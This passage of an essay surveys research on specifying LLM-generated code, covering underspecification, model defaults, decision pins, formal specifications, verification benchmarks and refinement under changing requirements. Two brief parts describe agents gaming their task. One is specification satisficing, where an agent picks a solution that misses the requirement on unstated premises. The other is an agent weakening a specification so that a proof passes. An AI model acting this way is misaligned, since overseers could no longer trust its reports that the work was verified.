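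The hidden tests also make the result harder to interpret. Onagh and Nayebi based them partly on the task descriptions and partly on "plausible domain rules" of their own, so a program could fail for making a reasonable choice that differed from theirs. The full template also asked people about invariants, edge cases and ties, which the researchers used as categories for classifying failures. It may have helped partly by directing people's attention to what the tests would check.

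It is hard to tell which parts of the template mattered most. Specifications with invariants or prohibited behaviours had 2.6 times the odds of passing a hidden test, but only the full template asked for these. Specifications with acceptance criteria had lower odds of success. Onagh and Nayebi suspect that harder specifications included such criteria more often. A simpler explanation is that only the short template had a field for them, so the people who wrote them were mostly in the less successful group.

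Completing a template also made people think before they prompted, and Onagh and Nayebi accept that they measured the effect of the whole exercise, not just the wording it produced. People did not always include what they had written in their prompts. Those with the full template mentioned 60% of its contents, compared with 45% for those with the short one.

### Confidence, and a change of rules

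Before seeing any results, participants predicted how many hidden tests their program would pass. Those without a template overestimated by about 23 percentage points, even though their programs had passed all their own tests. Those with the short template overestimated by about 6 points, and those with the full template underestimated by 22.

People with the full template were wrong by almost as much as those without one, but in the other direction, although Onagh and Nayebi describe the result as better calibration. Too much doubt is usually the safer mistake because it leads to more checking, but that takes time, and people may also reject good code.

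The researchers then added a rule to each task. Friday meetings could not start after 15:00, and at least one resource had to remain unallocated. Participants updated their programs, and the researchers counted regressions in the hidden tests. The totals below are calculated from the reported group averages.

| | No template | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a regression | 2 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
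| Tests lost across the group | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Tests lost per affected program | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |

Onagh and Nayebi conclude that fuller specifications made regressions more common but shallower. The regressions were shallower only compared with those under the short template, since people with no template also lost one test per affected program. Only eight programs regressed, so one or two different outcomes could reverse the pattern. Programs written without a template also had fewer passing tests to lose.

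ChatGPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones would probably guess better about working hours or edge cases. But a model still has to find an organisation's own rules somewhere, just as it would have to find the turnstile's 760 milliseconds.

### Where do the missing decisions come from?

A model often fills a gap in the specification the same way every time, which makes the gap hard to notice. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give the example of a function that returns the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the hidden tests accepted only the largest whole number.

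Richter and Papadakis call this "semantic collapse", because the model's answers collapse onto one interpretation. They tested three models. Even with the original wording, consistent but wrong interpretations affected about 3% of tasks in one benchmark, over 10% in another and up to 32% in a third. When they deliberately made the wording defective in the second benchmark, the rate rose above 50%.

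Generating more programs gives only limited reassurance. If k programs all behave alike, we can be confident that a different interpretation is rare, where

k = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up

Here ε is the highest chance of a different interpretation we would tolerate, and δ is the risk of being misled. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, k is 29. But 29 identical programs show only what the model tends to do, and they would look the same whether its interpretation was right or wrong.

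Tests that a model writes may not reveal the decision either. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had three models write 600 sets of tests for 40 short programming tasks, each with one open decision. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished the two possible behaviours. For example, tests for the volume of a sphere might all use positive radii and never show what happens with a negative one.

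When an agent works on an existing project, it bases many of its decisions on the surrounding code. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four agents tasks with two acceptable solutions, such as whether to return an identifier as the number 1 or the text "1". With no examples, all four agents preferred the same solution in each of six cases. When the existing code consistently used the other solution, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

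The location of the examples mattered. The agents followed three example files 96% of the time when the files handled the same kind of data, but only 4% of the time when they handled a related kind. Copying nearby code is usually sensible because it keeps a project consistent, but code seldom shows why earlier developers wrote it that way, so an agent may copy an accident as faithfully as a deliberate rule. A written instruction overrode the existing code most reliably, working in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 for an example of the preferred style.

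Agents can also miss rules that are present in the code but not labelled as rules. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent translating an old system kept the explicit checks but missed conditions hidden in settings and database queries. One of these conditions stopped users from deleting certain codes, which the old program loaded from its database at start-up.

Sometimes a model fills a gap with an assumption about the world. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent considers a solution that meets the requirement, then settles on one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The paper's definition of this behavior builds on Zave and Jackson's argument from assumptions about the world (W) and a specification (S) to a requirement (R). The agent's solution satisfies R only if W includes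 premises that the agent added. A person could have rejected those premises if the agent had written them down.

### Do the defaults stay the same?

A default is what a model does when nobody specifies otherwise. Some defaults change considerably between versions of a model. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports how several versions of Anthropic's Claude answered identical requests in small starter projects. One request was to "add caching", which means keeping recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute or fetch them again. The model could write its own cache or use an existing product such as Redis.

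| Model | Share of caching answers with a hand-written cache |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57% |

The choice affects how the software behaves. An in-memory cache works well while only one copy of the program is running. With two copies, each has its own cache, and one may show old data after the other has updated it. Fable 5 named Redis as the eventual replacement in all 16 of its hand-written caches, and in one case wrote that its solution suited "a single-process deployment". Running as a single process is a domain assumption, and writing it down gives the developer a chance to notice when it stops being true.

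Other defaults changed little. Stripe's share of the answers about payments rose from 91% to 100%, and GitHub Actions dominated its category in both rounds. The caching figures are based on few answers, for example 28 for Fable 5. Amplifying sells similar research to companies that want models to choose their products.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared stated and unstated requirements in prompts for language-model applications that gave travel advice, explained code or wrote product descriptions. For each application, they collected 20 plausible requirements, then included some in the prompt and left out others. When a newer version of the model replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, the model was 48% less likely to produce text that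 readers could skim.

These losses are difficult to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that worked everywhere for identifying which individual answers would get worse. Its tests included programming problems. A team that changes models therefore has to test the behaviour it cares about, including behaviour that nobody wrote down.

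A requirement can still be open to interpretation when the prompt includes a number. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had different versions of Claude Opus judge research papers. With no guidance on how strict to be, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, they accepted 92% and 12%. An acceptance rate describes the whole set of submissions and doesn't specify what makes a single paper good enough. A rule such as "no meetings after 15:00 on Fridays" leaves much less to interpretation.

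### When is it efficient to say nothing?

One reply is that leaving things unsaid is efficient when the defaults are good. People leave most things unsaid when they talk to each other, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers, too, routinely use other people's code based on a brief description and many unwritten assumptions.

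The travel, code and product experiments partly support this reply. Models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements at least 98% of the time. They also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts when the researchers left them out, so developers often state requirements unnecessarily.

Stating every requirement can even make a model's results worse. GPT-4o followed individual instructions almost perfectly, but when Yang, Shi and colleagues gave it 19 at once, its average accuracy fell to 85%. An automatic method that chose which requirements to state improved a smaller model's results by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better, but people would still need time to read and maintain the lists.

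The reply works best for widely shared conventions. The models met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that applied in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. People are also likely to forget these special cases, and checking a few ordinary answers won't reveal that they are missing.

It also matters whether anyone will notice a bad default. If a program shows dates in the wrong format, the user can see it and ask for a correction. The cash machine's reference numbers would look normal to anyone who did not know the customer's PIN. Security rules therefore belong in the specification even when a model would probably follow them without being told.

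A team that keeps its code can rely on defaults more safely than one that regenerates it. Once a model has written a cache into the code, a new version of the model does not change it. In spec-as-source, the team keeps only the specification, so each time a model regenerates the code, it makes a new choice about everything the specification leaves out. A default that was harmless in a one-off program then has to stay the same across every future model.

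Mitsui proposes a compromise in which people record only the decisions that matter. A model lists the open points in a request, then writes two throwaway programs that settle one of those points differently and finds an input for which their results differ. The person chooses the result she wants. Mitsui calls the saved input and result a "decision pin". In the refinement calculus, the pin strengthens the postcondition for that input, and it also serves as a test.

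In Mitsui's trials, two models wrote pins that captured the intended decision for 85% and 90% of the 40 tasks. Newly generated programs gave the chosen result for the pinned input in all 210 attempts. A clearly worded rule in English guided the models just as well, so the main advantage of a pin is that a computer can check it. Deciding which points to pin is difficult. A model asked to look for gaps in the requirements found the important one every time, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17.3% of them concerned the decision that mattered.

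## Can a language model write the formal specification as well as the code?

Current models can often write correct formal specifications for short, clearly described programs. They have also become very good at proving that code meets a specification. It is still hard to tell whether a specification matches what the user wants, because such a proof doesn't test the specification itself.

A decision pin fixes the right result for one input, while a formal specification can cover every input. Few developers know how to write a formal specification, but if a language model could write it for them, they would get the guarantee that refinement offers without learning the logic behind it.

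### Intent formalization

In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues that better code generation will not make generated software reliable. He thinks developers need intent formalization, his term for automatically translating informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. These specifications range from single tests to complete descriptions, and a team can choose how complete to make them. In the examples below, "remove duplicates" means removing every copy of any number that appears more than once.

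| Kind of specification | Example | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs once in the input is in the result | Checks the condition each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition, stated for all possible lists | Proves that the program always meets it |
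| Domain-specific language | A complete description of a network message | Generates the program from the description |

Tests and code contracts work in any ordinary programming language. Logical contracts need a verifier, such as Verus, which checks Rust programs, or the one built into the language Dafny. Lahiri sees all four as a complement to tools like GitHub's Spec Kit, which uses prose specifications that a machine cannot check. His colleagues at Microsoft Research have built systems at several points along the range, including TiCoder at the lightest end.

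Early results were modest. In 2024, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had language models write postconditions for large Java projects from plain-language descriptions. According to *Intent Formalization*, the postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection, including some that an older tool for inferring specifications had missed.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. In terms of Wayne's set of acceptable programs, an unsound specification excludes programs the user would accept, and an incomplete one includes programs she would reject.

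Lahiri estimates both properties from tests. To check soundness, he takes tests with correct results and sees whether the specification accepts them all. To check completeness, he mutates the results, meaning that he changes each one into something wrong, and measures

completeness = mutated results rejected / all mutated results

Neither check needs a program, so a team can run both before anyone writes the code.

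Lahiri's main example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for finding the common elements of two arrays, a and b. It has two conditions:

- For every x, x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b).
- No element appears twice in the result.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The first condition restricts what may appear in the result but doesn't require anything to appear. Replacing the implication, ⇒, with an equivalence, ⇔, fixes this by requiring that x be in the result exactly when it is in both arrays.

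Mutated results make the difference visible. Suppose that a is [1, 2, 3] and b is [2, 3, 4], so the right answer is [2, 3]:

| Mutated result | Version with ⇒ | Version with ⇔ |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| Completeness | 50% | 100% |

The score depends on which mutations are used. Both versions accept [3, 2], which is a mistake only if the user cares about order. Lahiri notes that the mutations should resemble errors that people and models actually make, and that such errors are hard to find.

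The scores also depend on what the user wants. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], one user may want [2] and another [2, 2]. For the second user, the repaired specification is unsound because it forbids repeats.

The same test reveals a gap in Lahiri's own contract for removing duplicates, shown in the table of examples. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the contract accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because that result contains every number that occurs once in the input and no others. It also accepts [4, 3, 1]. The contract separates two readings of the request, as Lahiri intended, but it is incomplete for most users.

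Gaps like these are easy to overlook. Lahiri applied the automatic checks to a larger set of specifications and found three that human reviewers had labelled wrongly and two with copying errors.

### Repairing a specification one requirement at a time

Soundness and completeness scores show that a specification is flawed but not which part to change. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with VeriSpecGen. The system writes specifications in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check.

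Suppose that the request is to find the most frequent element in a list. VeriSpecGen first has a model split it into separate requirements, such as "the list is not empty", "no other element occurs more often" and a rule for ties. The model then writes three kinds of test for each requirement:

- an input with its correct output, which the specification should accept
- an invalid input, which the precondition should reject
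- a valid input with a wrong output, which the postcondition should reject

VeriSpecGen records which requirement each test belongs to, and Lean tries to prove or disprove that the specification handles each test correctly. If the specification accepts 2 as the answer for [1, 2] when the rule for ties requires 1, the record links the failed test to that rule, and the model rewrites only the corresponding clause. Once every test passes, the model writes new tests to try to make the specification fail.

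Ye and colleagues evaluated the system on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 small tasks in Lean, using hidden tests that VeriSpecGen never saw. They also tried simpler methods. The figures are the percentage of specifications that the benchmark accepted:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| The model judges and revises its own work | 72.2% | 27.0% |
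| The model revises after failed tests | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the attempts to break the specification | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Repeated revision made the smaller model perform worse unless it was also given the requirement that had failed. The larger model improved with every method, but most when it worked requirement by requirement.

VERINA's tasks are small. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) reports a median program length of one line for the 46 tasks with human-written reference proofs and eight lines for the others. VeriSpecGen also has a weakness that matters more outside a benchmark. It gets the expected output for each test by running a program that a language model wrote. If that program breaks ties wrongly, the tests will push the specification towards the same mistake.

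### Letting a model choose the refinement steps

The laws of refinement determine what a developer must prove, but not which law to apply or which invariant to use. A language model is well suited to making these choices because a prover can reject the bad ones.

At POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Automated program refinement*, presented a system called Refine4LLM that works this way. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI*, describe the procedure:

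1. The user writes a formal specification, with a model's help.
2. The model picks a refinement law and writes the code that goes with it.
3. The system works out the proof obligation, and an automatic prover tries to discharge it.
4. If the proof fails, the model receives the error, possibly with a counterexample, and tries again.
5. After several failures, the system backtracks to the previous step and the model picks another law.

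In an earlier version of this work, *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot for a program that finds the square root of a real number N. Both programs used bisection and started the upper bound at N. This fails when N is between 0 and 1, because the square root is then larger than N (the square root of 0.25 is 0.5). It is almost the same mistake as starting hi at n in the derivation of the integer square root. When the researchers pointed it out, GPT-4 wrote a new program that never stopped for some inputs, including 5.

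In the refinement system, the model began with the specification

x,y:[N ≥ 0 ∧ e > 0, x² ≤ N < y² ∧ y ≤ x + e]

where e is the permitted error. It chose to split the task in two, first finding any bounds with x² ≤ N < y² and then bringing them together. For the first part it proposed x := 0 and y := N + 1. The prover had to show that N < (N + 1)², which is true. With y := N, the obligation would have been N < N², and the proof would have failed.

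Cai and colleagues tested this version on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and on EvalPlus, which has the same tasks with about 80 times as many tests. They could write formal specifications for 157 of the tasks.

| Method | Passed HumanEval | Passed EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the English description | 145 of 164 | 128 of 164 |
| GPT-4 with the description and the formal specification | 148 of 157 | 142 of 157 |
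| Refinement from the formal specification | 150 of 157 | 150 of 157 |

On the stricter tests, giving GPT-4 the formal specification closed most of the gap, even without proofs. Some of that improvement may come from dropping the seven tasks that the researchers could not formalize. GPT-4 translated 115 of the 157 specifications correctly by itself, and people checked them all. The system accepted some loops without a proof that they finish, which weakens the guarantee.

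*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) applies the same idea to computer chips. A postcondition is of little use for a circuit that may run indefinitely, so the paper adds a condition that must hold throughout execution. Its system has 26 basic laws. The model only answers specific questions, such as what the next value of a register should be. The system then picks the matching law, uses Dafny to check the obligations and changes the design.

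One of their examples is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers in registers a and b. The contract requires that the greatest common divisor of a and b never changes. The model first proposed that every clock cycle should reduce a + b. Dafny found a counterexample in which a and b are equal, so their sum cannot be reduced without changing the divisor. The system backtracked, and the model split the problem into three cases: if a is larger, the circuit subtracts b from a; if b is larger, it subtracts a from b; and if they are equal, it changes nothing. This is Euclid's method, which the contract did not mention.

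Li and colleagues compared their system with ordinary generation on 236 design problems from three benchmarks. They found 26 of the problems defective, for example because the tests contradicted the description. On the other 210, their system passed 201 using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the same model passed 200 when it wrote each design in one go. Refinement hardly changed the score, but it produced a proof for each design, which the tests could not provide.

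In nine of the defective problems, the description requires one behaviour and the tests expect another, so a design can pass only by departing from the description. A system of agents that could see the tests passed eight of the nine. The refinement system could not see the tests, and its proof kept each design faithful to whatever contract the system was given. It passed none of the nine, but passed six after Li and colleagues changed the descriptions to agree with the tests.

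### When the specification generates the code

If a specification language is narrow enough, an ordinary compiler can turn the specification into a correct program, so the model never has to write code. *Intent Formalization* describes 3DGen, which uses this approach for parsers, the programs that read incoming network messages. Attackers often target parsers because anyone can send them a malformed message.

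Internet standards describe message formats in English. In 3DGen, several language-model agents translate this prose into 3D, a small language for binary formats. The system generates test messages from the draft and uses the test results to improve it. EverParse then compiles the finished description into C or Rust, with a proof that the parser follows the description and never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats, including those for DNS and QUIC, which web browsers use.

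EverParse guarantees only that the code matches the 3D description, so if the agents misread the standard, the code will reproduce their mistake. A network standard is still a much better starting point than most requests, because it is a public text that engineers wrote for other people to implement.

Other evidence also supports having the model write the specification and leaving the code to conventional tools. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with programs that construct code from formal specifications by logical methods. One test used 433 specifications of systems that react to a stream of inputs. The conventional tool solved 396, in an average of 4.6 seconds each, while GPT-5 solved 229 at best, in an average of 107 seconds each. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem, and newer models would probably solve more. However, the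 conventional tool works only when someone has already written the specification in its language.

### How well do models do at all three tasks?

*P3* (2026) sorts benchmarks of verified code by what the model has to write. In some, the specification and the code are supplied and the model writes only the proof. In VERINA and CLEVER, the model writes the specification, the code and the proof. CLEVER consists of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval.

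Scoring a specification is harder than scoring a program. One method is to look for a proof that the specification is equivalent to a reference specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) cautions that failing to find such a proof does not show that the two differ. Comparing their wording cannot replace the search for a proof. In one VERINA run, a generated specification of the integer square root was equivalent to the reference, though the two texts were only moderately similar.

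VeriContest, a newer and larger benchmark, takes its problems from programming competitions. When it appeared in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest scores. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give its results on the first attempt:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code | 92.18% |
| Write the specification | 48.31% |
| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.95% |
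| Do all three from the description | 5.29% |

Proving was the weakest step by far, but five months later it was almost trivial. Serbanuta and colleagues, who build a verifier at Asymptotic, translated all 1,007 problems into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one in about 35 hours, for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Smaller models could do it too. Claude Sonnet 5.5, on its lowest effort setting, proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest.

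These agents had more attempts than GPT-5.5 and worked in a different proof language, so the results are not directly comparable. But Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's original rules on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on only one.

When proofs are this easy to produce, the hard part is stating the right thing to prove. New software has no agreed specification until somebody writes one, and the VeriContest figures roughly show how much this matters. If proving always succeeded and the other scores stayed the same, the success rate for all three tasks would be about 0.92 × 0.48, or 44%, and the specification would cause most of the failures. This assumes that the steps are independent. A newer model would probably also write better specifications, but Serbanuta and colleagues did not test this because the benchmark gave their agents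 the specifications.

Even translating those specifications into Lean required checks that a proof could not provide. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. An agent reviewed another 169 individually, but only a sample of 40 from a further 178. It found no errors.

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to scoring the steps separately, because a model's specification changes what it has to do next. A fuller specification gives the model more to prove, while one that wrongly excludes difficult inputs makes the proof easier. Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, and each model must build on the specification it wrote.

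A model succeeds on a problem only if the verifier accepts its code and if its specification covers every obligation on a list that people prepared. The specification's postcondition must imply each required postcondition. Its precondition must be implied by the required one, so a model cannot succeed by ruling out valid inputs. Morgan's refinement laws likewise allow a postcondition to be strengthened and a precondition to be weakened. Qian and colleagues conclude that the specifications models write for themselves remain a major bottleneck.

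The model must also keep its specification fixed once it starts on the code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that proofs sometimes fail because the specification is wrong, so repairing specifications is a normal part of verification. But an agent that may change both the code and the specification can make any proof succeed by weakening the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues prevented this by rejecting any proof that altered even one character of the theorem.

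### Who can tell whether a specification is right?

Each of these scores relies on materials that people prepared in advance, such as hidden tests or a list of obligations. A user with a new request has no such materials. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) makes the same point about its own system, whose verifier shows only that the code meets the contract the model generated. That contract might require little more than safe use of memory, in which case almost any memory-safe program would pass.

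This objection is serious because most users cannot read a formal specification, and even the experts who could read the common-elements specification misjudged it. Researchers have suggested several ways to help.

Lahiri proposes cross-checking a specification against other descriptions of the same program, such as its code and comments. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this works well, using a formal model of a car's locks written by GPT-4o. The model allowed a driver to put the key into a car that was already locked. An automatic checker tested the model against a separate requirement, that the key must never be locked inside, and found a sequence of steps that violated it. GPT-4o then corrected the model. The requirement was useful because it was short enough for anyone to read and agree with. Lahiri similarly argues for invariants, because one well-chosen invariant for a whole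 module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

Cross-checking is much weaker when every description comes from the same misreading. In the collapse that Richter and Papadakis found, a model gives the same wrong interpretation every time, so its code, comments and specification would all agree. Asking for variety helps. Li and colleagues told a model to list the behaviours a contract left open and to write five different designs, and on every ambiguous problem at least two of the five behaved differently from each other. But such a disagreement doesn't show which version the user wants.

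Another suggestion is to translate the specification back into prose. Li and colleagues' system does this automatically, and a model compares the result with the original request. This should catch outright mistranslations but can miss omissions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a day when three people can meet and writes that "David is free on Monday or Tuesday". A model's first formal version required David to be free on at least one of those days but did not exclude the others, so the solver could have chosen Wednesday, when David is busy. Translated back into English, the faulty condition reads exactly like the user's sentence.

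Examples expose this kind of omission better. Most people would notice at once that a meeting on Wednesday is wrong, or that an empty list is a poor answer when two arrays share elements. The completeness checks can supply such examples, because the user can be asked about each mutated result that a specification accepts. She is still the only oracle, but she judges a concrete result instead of a logical formula. The TiCoder study suggests that this helps, though people can still get examples wrong.

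Examples cannot settle every question, however. The zoo's manager did not need to read S3 to say who may use a leftover credit, but she could not say whether 760 milliseconds is soon enough to lock the barrier.

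## What becomes of a proof of correctness when the requirements change?

A proof that a program meets a specification remains valid when the requirements change, but the specification may no longer describe what people want. How much assurance the proof still provides depends on how the new specification relates to the old one, which the refinement relation makes precise. Even a rule that sounds like a small addition may contradict the old specification.

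### Why requirements move

In 1980 Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, divided programs into three types according to what decides whether they are any good. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises the division:

| Type | What decides whether the program is right | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| S, for specified | A complete formal statement of the problem | Finding the lowest common multiple of two numbers |
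| P, for problem | How well an approximate solution works in practice | Playing chess |
| E, for embedded | How well the program serves a human activity that it has become part of | Stock control, share trading, operating systems |

A program that computes integer square roots is an S-type program. A customer may find that it is the wrong program, but no event in the world will change the definition of a square root. Chess also has exact rules, and a program could in principle play perfectly by working through every possible continuation. No computer can finish that calculation, so programmers approximate it and revise the approximation when the program plays badly.

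The zoo's turnstile program is E-type, the type that changes most. People discover what they left out of the specification when they use the program. The world also changes independently of the program, for example when a new law gives carers free entry. And the program itself changes the world around it. Suppose the turnstile works so well that the zoo stops staffing the gate. Parents with pushchairs, whom the clerk used to let in through a side door, now have no way in, so the zoo needs software for a second gate.

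In *Approach to a Theory of Software Process and Software Evolution*, Lehman (2000) treats every fact that a specification leaves out as an assumption, whether or not anyone left it out on purpose. The world has infinitely many such facts and a program is finite, so every E-type program rests on assumptions that nobody has listed. The W in W, S ⊢ R contains only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. Lehman adds that installing a program generally speeds up the changes that make its assumptions false. He calls these statements theorems, but the paper is a workshop sketch and gives no proofs.

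Lehman concluded that a proof about an E-type program may be "formally correct but useless", and that a program may fail its specification and still serve people well. But he did see a place for proofs. According to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of his 1980 article of the same title, he held that developers can always keep dividing a large program until every module is S-type and can have its own specification and proof. When the world changes, people need different modules, or need the same modules to do different things.

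### Building the program changes the specification too

Some changes to requirements begin with the programmers. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued against the advice to finish the specification before starting on the code. One of their two arguments is that the available technology may be unable to do what the specification requires. For example, a stack is a collection of items from which a program always takes the newest. If a programmer stores the stack in a fixed-length array, it can fill up, and somebody has to add a size limit to the specification.

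They also argue that people can get ideas for new requirements from an implementation. For example, a programmer writing the search command for a text editor borrows an existing pattern-matching routine. The routine happens to support wild cards, which stand for any text, so the designers decide to offer them and add them to the specification.

Swartout and Balzer's longer example is a controller for a package router. Packages slide down a branching set of pipes, and the controller sets the switch at each fork to send each package to its bin. No controller can meet the obvious specification, that every package reaches its bin, because packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and when one catches up with another there is no time to move the switch between them. Somebody therefore has to rewrite the specification to say when a package may go astray and what should happen then.

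In *A Rational Design Process* (1985), David Parnas and Paul Clements take a similar view of software projects in general, and give seven reasons why nobody derives a program from its requirements in an orderly way. For instance, many of the relevant facts come to light only during coding, and some of them invalidate the design. They think even the short derivations in textbooks are unreal, because each author has polished them into "what he wishes he had done".

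They nevertheless advise developers to fake the orderly process. The team should write the documents that an ideal project would have produced, correct them whenever it discovers a mistake, and record which alternatives it rejected and why. Mathematicians do much the same when they publish a tidy proof in place of the one they first found. Neither a proof nor a program's derivation is less valid because someone tidied it afterward.

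The pretence is useful when requirements change. Parnas and Clements helped write a requirements document for a naval aircraft's software, and years later the maintainers still used the document to decide what a change might alter and which tests to run. Parnas and Clements also insist that if a constant is in the code only "because it works", the documents should record that. A maintainer who finds 760 milliseconds in the turnstile software can change the figure safely only if she knows where it came from.

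Even a correct refinement can hide a change of requirements. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, describe a store of numbers with one operation that puts a number in and another that takes any number out. A developer refines it to a queue, which always returns the number that has waited longest. If the order doesn't matter, the queue is just an implementation choice. But if the customer needs every number to come out eventually, the original specification was incomplete, and the queue added a requirement.

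The proof is the same either way. The difference appears later, when a colleague replaces the queue with a stack, which is an equally valid refinement of the original store but can leave the oldest number waiting for ever.

### Weaker, stronger or neither

Suppose a developer has proved that a program P refines a specification S, written S ⊑ P, and the requirements then change, so that S′ replaces S. She now wants to know whether P also meets S′, while people whose own code uses P worry about whether a future program that meets S′ will still satisfy S.

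| How the specifications relate | Does P meet S′? | Does every program that meets S′ keep the promises of S? |
|---|---|---|
| S′ is weaker (S′ ⊑ S) | Yes | Not necessarily |
| S′ is stronger (S ⊑ S′) | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Neither refines the other | Not necessarily | No |

When the new specification S′ is weaker than the old specification S, the program P doesn't have to be checked again. Refinement is transitive, so S′ ⊑ S and S ⊑ P together give S′ ⊑ P. If the zoo allows the barrier 500 milliseconds to unlock instead of 250, software that met the old limit also meets the new one.

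Weakening a specification can still cause harm later. Suppose somebody relaxes the deadline for locking the barrier from 760 milliseconds to 800. The current program still locks it in time. But the argument that nobody enters without paying depended on the 760-millisecond deadline. A future program that took 790 milliseconds would meet the new specification and could let a quick visitor in free.

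When S′ is stronger than S, the developer has to recheck P against S′. For example, a program that takes 200 milliseconds to unlock the barrier would fail a new limit of 100 milliseconds. Code that relied on the old guarantees needs no new proof, because any replacement P′ that meets S′ also meets S, since S ⊑ S′ and S′ ⊑ P′.

When neither specification refines the other, proving that a program meets one does not prove that it meets the other. A single program may still satisfy both. One that always returns 4 satisfies "return an even number" and "return a positive number", though proving that the result is even does not show that it is positive. The editor's wild cards, however, make the old and new specifications conflict. Under the old specification, a search for 3*4 finds only those three characters, but with wild cards it also finds 304. No program can satisfy both specifications for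 that search, even though wild cards sound like a pure addition.

A change in the world can also invalidate the argument without changing S. If the zoo buys a faster turnstile that can admit visitors half a second apart, the old software still meets the old specification, and the proof of that remains valid. But the entailment W, S ⊢ R fails, because the new W no longer guarantees 760 milliseconds between pushes. To repair it, the developer strengthens S with an earlier deadline and then has to recheck the program against the new S.

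### The Friday rule

When a requirement changes, much can depend on the exact wording of the old specification. For example, Onagh and Nayebi gave their 72 developers a late change that barred meetings from starting after 15:00 on a Friday. Let V be the set of start times that fit the day's calendar and working hours, and let V′ be the set that also respects the new rule. V′ equals V from Monday to Thursday, but on Fridays it excludes starts after 15:00.

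The developers' task was to "suggest" start times. That could mean some valid times or all of them:

- Some: the old specification is result ⊆ V, and the new one is result ⊆ V′.
- All: the old specification is result = V, and the new one is result = V′.

Here ⊆ means that every time in the result belongs to the set. Take a Friday on which one-hour meetings could start at 12:00, 14:00, 15:00 or 16:00. The rule removes only 16:00, because a meeting at exactly 15:00 does not start after 15:00. This table shows which results each specification allows:

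| Result | Some, old | Some, new | All, old | All, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 12:00, 14:00, 15:00 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
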